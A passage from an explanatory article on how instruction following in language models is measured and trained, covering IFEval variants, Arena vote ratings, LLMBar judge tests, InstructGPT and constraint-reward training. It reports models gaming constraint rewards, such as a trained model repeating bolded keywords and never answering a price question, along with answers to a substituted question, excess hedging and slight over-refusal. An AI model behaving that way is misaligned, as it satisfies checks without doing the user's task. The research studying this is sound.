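- Three add a further constraint that is compatible with the originals and doesn't count towards the score.
- Three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, or put the same constraint in a slightly different task.

Another model, given the scoring code, checked the variants for errors. In a trial on 900 prompts with planted flaws, it caught 898.

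The new metric, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 had the best result among 46 models, passing 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th on the groups.

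Those drops look worse than they are, partly because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if every variant is as easy as the original. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time, less than the 78.4% it actually scored. Also, only a third of the variants are pure rewordings. On groups with just the original and its three rewordings, GPT-5 scored 90.4% and Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.4%. Rewording alone therefore seems to be a modest problem for the strongest model but a serious one for the weakest.

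Small changes to the numbers in an instruction can also affect compliance. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and co-authors varied the word limits in 48 prompts in steps of ten. Raising a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the higher limit is easier to satisfy. An IFEval score based on one limit per prompt will miss these failures.

### Passing every check and failing the user

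Suppose a user pastes in an article about a new tram line. The first half describes the route and stations, and the second explains why the line cost twice its budget. The user asks for a summary of what went wrong with the budget, in at most 80 words and without the word "scandal". The model returns 71 words about the route, the stations and the opening date.

A program counts 71 words in the summary, finds no "scandal", and marks both constraints as met. Instruction-level accuracy is 2/2 and prompt-level accuracy is 1/1, but the user has learned nothing about the budget. Neither score reflects this question substitution, because neither constraint concerns the subject of the summary. A clear and accurate 83-word account of the overrun would have failed the length constraint.

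A rubric can catch the mistake if it includes a criterion such as "Does the summary explain why the line went over budget?" The response would then meet two of three criteria and fail the all-or-nothing test. But whoever writes the rubric has to think of that criterion. "Is the response a summary of the article?" would let the wrong summary through. A summary with invented reasons for the overrun would meet even the better criterion unless the judge compared it with the article. He et al. deliberately left factual accuracy out of AdvancedIF so that it would measure instruction following alone.

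Real outputs can be much worse than this. Pyatkin and co-authors gave a word problem about a flower shop to a model they had trained to satisfy constraints. The problem asked how much the shop should cut its price to maximize profit, and the answer is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The model's output repeats the keywords in bold, over and over, and never mentions a price.

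In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) used IFEval to score a hypothetical model that returns the same meaningless string, such as "AAA", to every prompt. It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 that an online leaderboard lists for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The string earns points because it contains no commas or forbidden words and stays under any word limit. A score of 95 is still meaningful because it is far higher, but a model can earn some points through form alone. Dong and co-authors acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their extension checks whether the model did the task. They argue that a model must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is true, but the tram summary shows that satisfying them isn't enough.

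The "AAA" test is part of a larger critique of how researchers evaluate ill-defined tasks, those whose goals or standards of success are open to interpretation. Zhou and Shbita of IBM Research examined two such tasks. For one, complex instruction following, they reviewed six established benchmarks and concluded that none shows why a model failed. On ComplexBench, which combines program checks with a model judge, they report that scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% when the same judge ran again, and by 2 to 4% between the English and Chinese versions of the prompts. They also cite the 61.8% drop as evidence that IFEval scores fall when the wording changes, but they don't mention that the drop compares passing one prompt with passing ten.

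Their second task was turning written descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Two model judges scored each diagram on separate criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and the overall score was the equally weighted average of these. Adjusting the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.71 to 80.58 and that of Granite 3.3 8B from 58.90 to 73.90, but the overall score went down, so a developer who saw only that score would have concluded that the new prompt was worse. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the diagrams may have become less complete as their logic improved.

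## Do human votes and model judges reward answering the question asked?

A response can pass every check and still fail the user, as the summary of the tram article did, so developers also measure helpfulness by comparing responses. The person who wrote the prompt, or another language model acting as judge, picks the better of two responses without a list of constraints to check. Either judge can give a model credit for working out what the user meant, but can also prefer a polished response that answers a slightly different question.

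### How votes become ratings

The best-known public comparison site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, it ignores any votes cast after the names appear. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes so far.

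Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also turns labellers' choices into a reward model's scores. But Arena gives each model a single rating across all prompts. It fits these ratings to the votes by logistic regression, so a rating reflects anything that leads people to vote for a model, such as accuracy, a friendly tone or neat bullet points.

In 2024 this put GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, surprisingly near the top. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compares GPT-4o-mini's responses with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and points to two differences: GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. Only the first is a matter of presentation, since a user who gets a refusal has good reason to vote for the other response.

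### Removing length and formatting

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two kinds of influence. They added four features of each response to the regression: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B then depends on the ratings $\beta$ and on the differences in style $z$:

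$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number into a probability, $\ell$ is the length of a response, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters favor one style feature. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes twenty extra tokens count much more when the shorter response has 20 tokens ($z=0.33$) than when it has 500 ($z=0.02$).

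Suppose that A always writes 600 tokens, B always writes 200, and A wins 60% of their contests. Without style terms, A gets the higher rating. The length difference is $z=0.5$, and if the regression has estimated from other contests that $\gamma=1$, length alone adds 0.5 to A's side of the formula. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.41, so A's rating must be about 0.09 below B's. The regression now predicts that A would win 48% of contests between responses of equal length. In practice, the regression can estimate $\gamma$ because the lengths of a model's responses vary between contests.

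GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Longer responses may also be better, and the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. In one of their examples, a model writes out its steps on a reasoning question. The steps make the response longer and may also make it more accurate, so the regression can attribute some of the model's strength to length.

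Arena has since applied the same technique to other influences on votes. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a response to the regression, and planned to extend this control to every category of the leaderboard. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes in these contests favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Since May 2026 the regression has included a term for each bias.

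### Letting a model pick the winner

Votes take time to collect, so researchers began using models as judges. Two benchmarks from 2023 made the practice common. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each response with a reference model's response to the same instruction and reports how often the tested model wins. MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade responses to a fixed set of two-turn conversations. Like human voters, model judges favor long responses, so a later version of AlpacaEval uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. Li and colleagues cite this adjustment as a precedent for their own method.

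Researchers usually validated model judges by checking how often they agreed with people. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, object that people often disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, two human raters gave the same verdict 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some comparisons also have no right answer. In one dataset, an instruction asked for a question that requires a yes or no answer, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?" Both questions meet the request, so matching this label doesn't show that a judge can recognize when an instruction has been followed.

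### Would a judge notice a different question?

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, so that each comparison has a right answer. They took 100 pairs from existing datasets and edited them until one response was objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial pairs, designed to mislead a judge, and most of them test directly for question substitution.

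The researchers built the largest adversarial group by matching similar instructions. For each instruction, they searched the same dataset for the most similar one that was still different enough to need another answer. The correct response came from a relatively weak model answering the original instruction. The wrong response was an existing answer to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. In one pair, the instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct response is "96". The wrong response explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube and gives the formula $6s^2$. It is accurate, clear and longer, but it answers "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The weak model had answered 144, and the researchers corrected the number by hand.

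For a second group, GPT-4 wrote the neighboring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the question is about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", and the wrong response explains the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry". One smaller group contains responses that GPT-4 wrote to look helpful without being helpful, and another contains pairs that the researchers wrote themselves. In one of those pairs, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response says that there was an independence referendum. The wrong one is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that doesn't mention the vote.

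In LLMBar, the response labeled as better can also be a clarifying question. When a user asks for a nickname, the preferred response asks for an interesting fact about the user, while the other offers the nickname "Nickname".

The table shows how often judges chose the right response in each adversarial group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Origin of the wrong response | Pairs | ChatGPT, plain prompt | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt |
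|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a similar instruction from the dataset | 134 | 17.9 | 64.2 | 85.4 |
| Answer to a similar instruction by GPT-4 | 92 | 29.3 | 76.6 | 89.7 |
| Unhelpful response by GPT-4 | 47 | 43.6 | 76.6 | 72.3 |
| Pair composed by the researchers | 46 | 37.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Average of the four groups | 319 | 32.0 | 73.1 | 82.8 |

ChatGPT's scores look worse than they should because the set consists largely of pairs it got wrong. Before editing the pairs by hand, the researchers ran four ChatGPT-based judges on every candidate pair, with the responses in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. GPT-4's results are more informative. With a plain prompt asking which response was better, it chose the answer to the wrong question in more than a third of the pairs in the largest group. On the 100 pairs from existing datasets, it was right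 93.5% of the time.

People did much better on the adversarial pairs. Two of the paper's authors who had not built the dataset agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs, or 95%. But they were experts, and they were choosing the response that better followed the instruction, which is a narrower task than choosing the better response.

Narrowing the task helped GPT-4 too. When the researchers told it to prioritize following the instruction and not to credit content beyond what the instruction asked for, its adversarial score rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and answer before judging. When it had the same rules but was asked to explain its reasoning before the verdict, it scored only 76.6%, because the explanations often leaned towards the more polished response. GPT-4 therefore scored low with the plain prompt partly because of what the researchers had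 asked it to judge.

### How well current judges do

Newer judges catch most of these substitutions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1% and GPT-5 mini 85.3%. The prompt emphasized instruction following, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4's results under the stricter prompts, and the improvement over those is modest. The pairs have also been public since 2023 and may be in the newer judges' training data.

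IF-RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues, is harder. It has 842 instructions, including conversations and system prompts, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For each instruction, one model wrote eight responses, and scripts or human annotators recorded which constraints each response satisfied. One response counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other does and at least one more. The annotators also removed pairs in which the worse response had better writing or formatting. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a judge notices broken constraints, whereas LLMBar includes worse responses that are more polished.

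Judges have to rank the responses, and Kendall's correlation measures how well they do it. It is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 when the ranking is no better than chance, and $-1$ when every pair is reversed. With a checklist of the constraints, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609, the highest score of any model, and people scored 0.755. If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro would have ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. The model judges were better at confirming that a response satisfied a constraint than at spotting violations. They fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and social situation.

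Judges often have to work without a checklist, as voters do. Removing the checklist lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average correlation from 0.572 to 0.513. The whole drop came from conversations and system prompts. On single requests, it did slightly better without the checklist, at 0.589 against 0.561. GPT-5 mini showed much the same pattern, with no real change on single requests. Strong judges can apparently find the constraints in one message but miss some when they are spread across a conversation or a system prompt. GLM-4.6, a weaker judge, did worse without the checklist on every kind of instruction, and its average fell from 0.422 to 0.270.

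When a developer's system prompt conflicted with the user's message, many judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, although the system prompt should take priority. On a subset where these conflicts were frequent, GLM-4.6 scored $-0.568$, far worse than guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.161.

These gaps matter less when a judge only has to choose one good response. In a separate test on 300 new instructions, judges without checklists picked the response they considered best out of eight. Llama 3.1 8B, whose rankings on the benchmark had no correlation with the correct ones, chose responses that satisfied 79.6% of the constraints on average. GPT-5 mini's choices satisfied 85.7%. That is a real improvement, but most of the responses were fairly good to begin with. All of the judges predate the newest models, so the best current judge may do better.

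### Consistent verdicts, changing reasons

A judge can give the same verdict every time without a sound basis. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this on two simulated human-resources tools, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 texts from invented employee profiles and then judged whether each text followed its instructions. Each model judged every text 90 times, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable.

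On average, the verdicts on a given question agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often changed. Shergadwala grouped the reasons for each verdict by meaning and measured what share fell into the largest group. For a 200-word limit on performance reviews, the share was 19%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and approve the text both times. The share was 35% when a judge had to say whether a career statement felt action-oriented. Reasons were much steadier when the evidence consisted of distinct items in the text, with a share of 96% for a requirement to include at least two project examples.

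Shergadwala concludes that judges invent evidence to justify a verdict of compliance. The results don't establish this, because the study measured consistency rather than correctness. A text of about 190 words meets a 200-word limit whether the judge counts 185 or 192, so an unreliable count can still lead to the right verdict. Miscounts matter most near the limit, where a small error changes the verdict, and an auditor who sees only a long run of identical verdicts would have no warning. Shergadwala recommends leaving anything countable to ordinary code and using model judges for tone and meaning. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by having the judge write a small program to do the counting.

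### Why a vote and a compliance score can disagree

In the tram example, a vote would be a better guide than the compliance score, because the user would probably prefer the account of the budget despite its three extra words. The compliance score is the better guide for the two responses about Catalonia, because a voter might enjoy the paragraph of background and choose it, while any sensible rubric would include a check on whether the response says what happened on that date.

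A disagreement between votes and compliance scores could therefore mean one of two things. The first is that presentation sways voters. Arena's votes provide some direct evidence for this, because a response doesn't become more useful by appearing on the left of the screen. Rankings also changed when Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, which fits this interpretation. LLMBar shows that an attractive response to the wrong question can mislead a model judge, but it didn't test ordinary voters.

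The other interpretation is that voters give credit for useful content that no checklist mentions. Arena's voters wrote the prompts, so unlike a contract labeller or a model judge, they know what they meant. They may reward a warning about a mistake in their plan or an example that makes an explanation clear. Such additions make a response longer, so controlling for length may remove credit for some of what made it helpful. The drop in GPT-4o-mini's ranking fits this interpretation too, since the regression doesn't show how much of the extra text was padding.

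Both interpretations are probably true to some extent, but the votes alone can't show in what proportion, because a vote doesn't record the reason for it. Arena's ratings therefore can't show how often people chose an answer to a question they hadn't asked. An experiment could separate the two interpretations by showing some voters a response as the model wrote it and others the same content with the headings removed or the wording tightened. If the two groups voted differently, presentation would be the cause. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of this kind.

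Users' reactions to a response are another source of evidence. In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) that uses signals such as retries and expressions of disapproval. One of its scores, steerability, originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got the task right the first time earned none. Since September, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, so a model now benefits from not needing correction.

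## Does tuning make models follow requests better, and at what cost?

In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, hired raters judged that tuning made GPT-3 much better at following requests. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment compared a pretrained model directly with tuned versions of itself. More recent open projects publish scores after each stage of training. In those projects, preference tuning mainly raises how often a judge prefers the model's responses, while compliance with explicit constraints usually improves most when training rewards it directly.

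### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI found its labellers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened applicants by testing how well they could identify and respond to sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of those hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3, each in sizes of up to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

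- the pretrained model alone
- the pretrained model with a prefix of examples in front of each prompt, to get it into the habit of following instructions
- a model after supervised fine-tuning
- InstructGPT, which had preference tuning as well

Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prefixes, and the team used the one whose responses got the highest score from the reward model.

The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

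Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 for more than its style. When they recorded specific failures, InstructGPT was less likely to miss the correct instruction entirely and more likely to satisfy explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks that should draw only on a supplied text, such as summaries, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The labellers may have favored InstructGPT because it was trained on their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, the new labellers came from the same two companies and, like the first group, hadn't written the prompts. The prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were similar on prompts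 that customers had written for GPT-3.

Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a model that perfectly matched one labeller's preferences would still often produce the response another labeller liked less.

### How much comes from imitation

Fine-tuning on labellers' examples and preference tuning both helped. Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the fine-tuned model, and InstructGPT highest. The largest InstructGPT beat the fine-tuned model of the same size 73.4% of the time. This is a good estimate of what preference tuning added, because InstructGPT started from a model already fine-tuned on the labellers' examples.

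Supervised fine-tuning depends heavily on which requests the examples contain. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model beat a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's far smaller set only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. The researchers attribute this to academic collections favoring tasks with answers that are easy to score. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

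Tuning the largest model took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much, and reinforcement learning used under 2%. These figures don't include the labellers' time.

The superficial alignment hypothesis could explain why so little training changes a model so much. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it the format and style of an answer. InstructGPT fits this view in some respects. It could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It also often replied in English to people who had written in another language.

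Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six open-weight models with what simple classifiers could recover from the models' internal states. When the task was to judge whether a statement was true, including statements with a "not" in them, the classifiers could recover the truth almost perfectly even before tuning. Several of the pretrained models gave answers that didn't use this information, and tuning fixed that. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, tuning made the answers worse on average, although classifiers could still tell the texts apart. Two of the models had published checkpoints from every stage, and in both, this decline happened during supervised fine-tuning.

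Both tasks are narrow judgements, so they reveal little about requests in general. But they show that tuning can make a model answer a question better or worse without much change in the relevant information inside it.

### What InstructGPT lost

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Raising $\beta$, which sets the strength of the objective's penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not fully restore the reading scores and greatly reduced the reward. Mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. It reduced all the drops in score and barely changed labellers' preferences, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

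InstructGPT also learned to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging in general because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

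Tuned models still performed worse when an instruction combined several constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Tuning also made InstructGPT better at following harmful instructions. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers deferred the question of when a model should refuse.

### Scores after each stage

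The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the data, code and intermediate models for its training recipes, so others can see the effect of each stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the institute pretrained its own models. The Think versions of Olmo 3 write out long reasoning before they answer.

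Both recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, continue with direct preference optimization, and end with reinforcement learning that includes verifiable rewards. The table gives scores after each stage. IFEval and IFBench measure compliance, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-adjusted win rates, with a model as the judge. The two projects tested differently, so the scores are best compared within each row.

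| Model | Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| | AlpacaEval | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| | AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
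| | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

Preference tuning raised every model's AlpacaEval score by 7 to 23 points. Its effect on compliance was much less consistent. IFEval scores rose by eight points for the smallest Tülu model, barely changed for the 70B model, and fell by two or three points for both Olmo models. IFEval scores in this range have a margin of error of about three points either way, so most of these changes could be due to chance, though the eight-point gain is probably real.

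Tülu's gain on IFEval may not reflect a general skill. About a fifth of the prompts in its preference data had verifiable constraints, which Lambert and colleagues drew from the same types that IFEval tests.

Olmo's preference data may help explain why its compliance didn't improve. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response in each pair from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and nobody compared the two. They assumed that the stronger model's response was better, which is reasonable for overall quality, but a strong model can still break a word limit that a weak one meets. No experiment tested this explanation.

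The same data suggests that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when copying the better one no longer helps. Further fine-tuning Olmo on Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but preference tuning it on pairs that matched the same kind of response with a worse one improved it on many benchmarks.

Preference tuning lowered Tülu's average score on six safety tests from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model, with a smaller drop at 405B. The safety scores of both Olmo models rose slightly at the same stage, so responses can become more popular without becoming less safe.

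### Rewarding compliance directly

Reinforcement learning added little to Tülu's compliance but a lot to Olmo's. In Olmo's recipe, short programs check each response against the constraints in its prompt and give a reward of 1 if it satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. Roughly 30,000 prompts are used for this training, each with up to five constraints. Some constraints come from IFEval's list and others from the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues created alongside IFBench. The full mixture of about 105,000 prompts also includes mathematics, coding and general chat.

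The algorithm has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt, then compares each response's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses satisfy every constraint, the average reward is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have $-0.25$. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

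For the 32B model, this stage raised the IFEval score from 80.6% to 89.0% and the IFBench score from 34.4% to 47.6%. Ettinger and colleagues then let training run for about three times as many steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench. Scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of compute. They had removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, so memorized prompts are unlikely to explain a gain this large.

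But judges rated the 32B model's responses lower on AlpacaEval, where its score fell from 78.6 after preference tuning to 74.2 in the first release and 69.1 in the second, the same as after supervised fine-tuning. The smaller model's score rose slightly, so the decline isn't inevitable. It's also unclear whether the constraint reward caused the decline, because the model was being trained on mathematics and coding at the same time. The training mixture even included about 21,000 chat prompts for which a model judge scored response quality. Training also omitted the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have let the model's style drift.

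Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can do far more damage, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the response does the task. The flower-shop answer that never gave a price came from a model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained this way.

### Partial credit and the reach of an instruction

All-or-nothing rewards work poorly when the constraints are hard, since a model may fail every attempt. This is especially likely when an instruction applies separately to many parts of a response, as in "Write ten titles of eight words each," where the model has to get the length right ten times.

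ScopeIF, the training method by Wen and colleagues, addresses this by dividing each constraint into three parts. The scope is the part of the response the constraint governs (in the example, every title), the target is what to measure there (the number of words), and the range is the set of allowed values (exactly eight). The researchers had language models combine such parts into nearly 17,000 training instructions with up to twelve constraints each.

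A judge model measures each target with the help of small counting programs. Wen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 5,350 constraints and found it was right 93.5% of the time. Fixed rules were right 86.0% of the time. The same judge without the programs was right 92.3% of the time, so the programs helped only a little.

The reward gives partial credit for near misses. For a constraint that governs $M$ parts of the response, the credit $g$ is

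$$g=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} e^{-3v_j}\Big)^{1/M}$$

where $v_j$ is how far part $j$ falls outside the allowed range, divided by a number that reflects the scale of that range. If a response satisfies $m$ of its $n$ constraints, and $\bar g$ is the average credit for the ones it breaks, the total reward is

$$R=\frac{m+\bar g}{n}$$

Suppose a user asks for three paragraphs of exactly 50 words each, with no commas. Two responses avoid commas and have 50 words in each of the first two paragraphs, but the last paragraph has 60 words in the first response and 100 in the second. An all-or-nothing reward gives both responses 0, and a reward for the share of constraints satisfied gives both 0.5. With 50 words as the scale, ScopeIF gives the first response 0.82 for length and the second 0.37, which makes their total rewards 0.91 and 0.68. Because the rewards differ, the model can learn that 60 words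 is better than 100.

Partial credit could lead a model to nearly satisfy every constraint without fully satisfying any. The formula prevents this because $\bar g$ is always less than 1, so any number of near misses counts for less than one more satisfied constraint.

Wen and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with this reward and with three alternatives, using the same instructions and constraint-checking method. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model satisfied every constraint under strict scoring.

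| Training | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-4B, IFBench | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.7 | 29.7 | 85.0 | 31.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 86.1 | 32.0 | 85.6 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 85.4 | 47.7 | 87.1 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of constraints satisfied | 85.8 | 48.0 | 88.4 | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, ScopeIF reward | 88.2 | 49.7 | 90.4 | 53.7 |

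The biggest difference on IFBench is between preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization raised scores by less than three points, even though its preference pairs came from the same constraint checks, while reinforcement learning with any of the rewards raised them by at least 14 points. Partial credit made a smaller difference. ScopeIF's lead over the reward for the share of constraints satisfied is only five prompts out of 300 for the 4B model and eight for the 8B model, too few to be confident in the lead. But ScopeIF scored higher in all four columns, and on the researchers' own test its lead was larger when constraints applied to nested parts of a response.

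Some related methods also reward compliance with instructions that a program can't check. One of them, VerIF, checks constraints such as length with rules and softer ones such as style with a model judge. It raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score to 42.3%, a smaller gain than ScopeIF's, but the two methods also used different training data.

After ScopeIF training, the 8B model scored higher on IFBench than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 40.0% in the same tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the newest model, but it is far more capable in most other ways. Precise compliance therefore seems to depend more on targeted training than on general ability. Still, on the researchers' own test, which averages almost five constraints per instruction, the trained model satisfied every constraint only 19.6% of the time.

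Wen and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability. Scores changed by at most one point on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. These tests have fixed right answers, so a model could keep its scores even if its letters and explanations became stilted. Olmo's AlpacaEval scores may reflect that kind of decline.

### Does training for long reasoning weaken compliance?

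Many recent models learn to reason at length before answering, mostly from mathematics and programming problems. Some excel at mathematics but follow instructions poorly. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B solved 94.6% of a mathematics benchmark but satisfied only 42.5% of IFEval's prompts. OpenThinker3 7B scored 94.5% and 51.7%. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring, so it couldn't have made an answer break a word limit.

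A model can reason well and also follow instructions. Qwen3 8B scored 95.1% on the same mathematics benchmark and 87.4% on IFEval. The comparison doesn't include the low-scoring models' results from before reasoning training, so it can't show whether that training made them worse at following precise instructions or whether they had never learned to do so.

An experiment on training data supports this second explanation. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, and it scored 35.7% on IFEval. They then repeated the training with one extra type of data at a time:

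- Examples with verifiable constraints raised the score to 70.4%.
- Ordinary chat raised it to 48.8%.
- Further reasoning examples, mostly mathematical, raised it to 53.4%.

The last addition did not lower the score, which suggests that reasoning practice does not in itself damage compliance. The type of reasoning data did matter, since replacing the programming examples with those from another collection lowered the score to 26.6%. Practice with constraints also lowered the model's score on one coding test from 35.4% to 25.0%.

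The finished Olmo models were trained in both, and Olmo 3.1 Think, which reasons at length, had the highest IFEval and IFBench scores of the ten models compared. Turning on reasoning can also help a model follow requests without further training, as Xu and colleagues found with Qwen3.5 27B.

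## Why can a reward model favour an answer to a different question?

A reward model should score how well a response answers the prompt. But an answer to a different question can also be clear, detailed and well organized. If the score depends mostly on those qualities, tuning will make polished answers more likely whether or not they answer the user's question.

### What the comparisons don't teach

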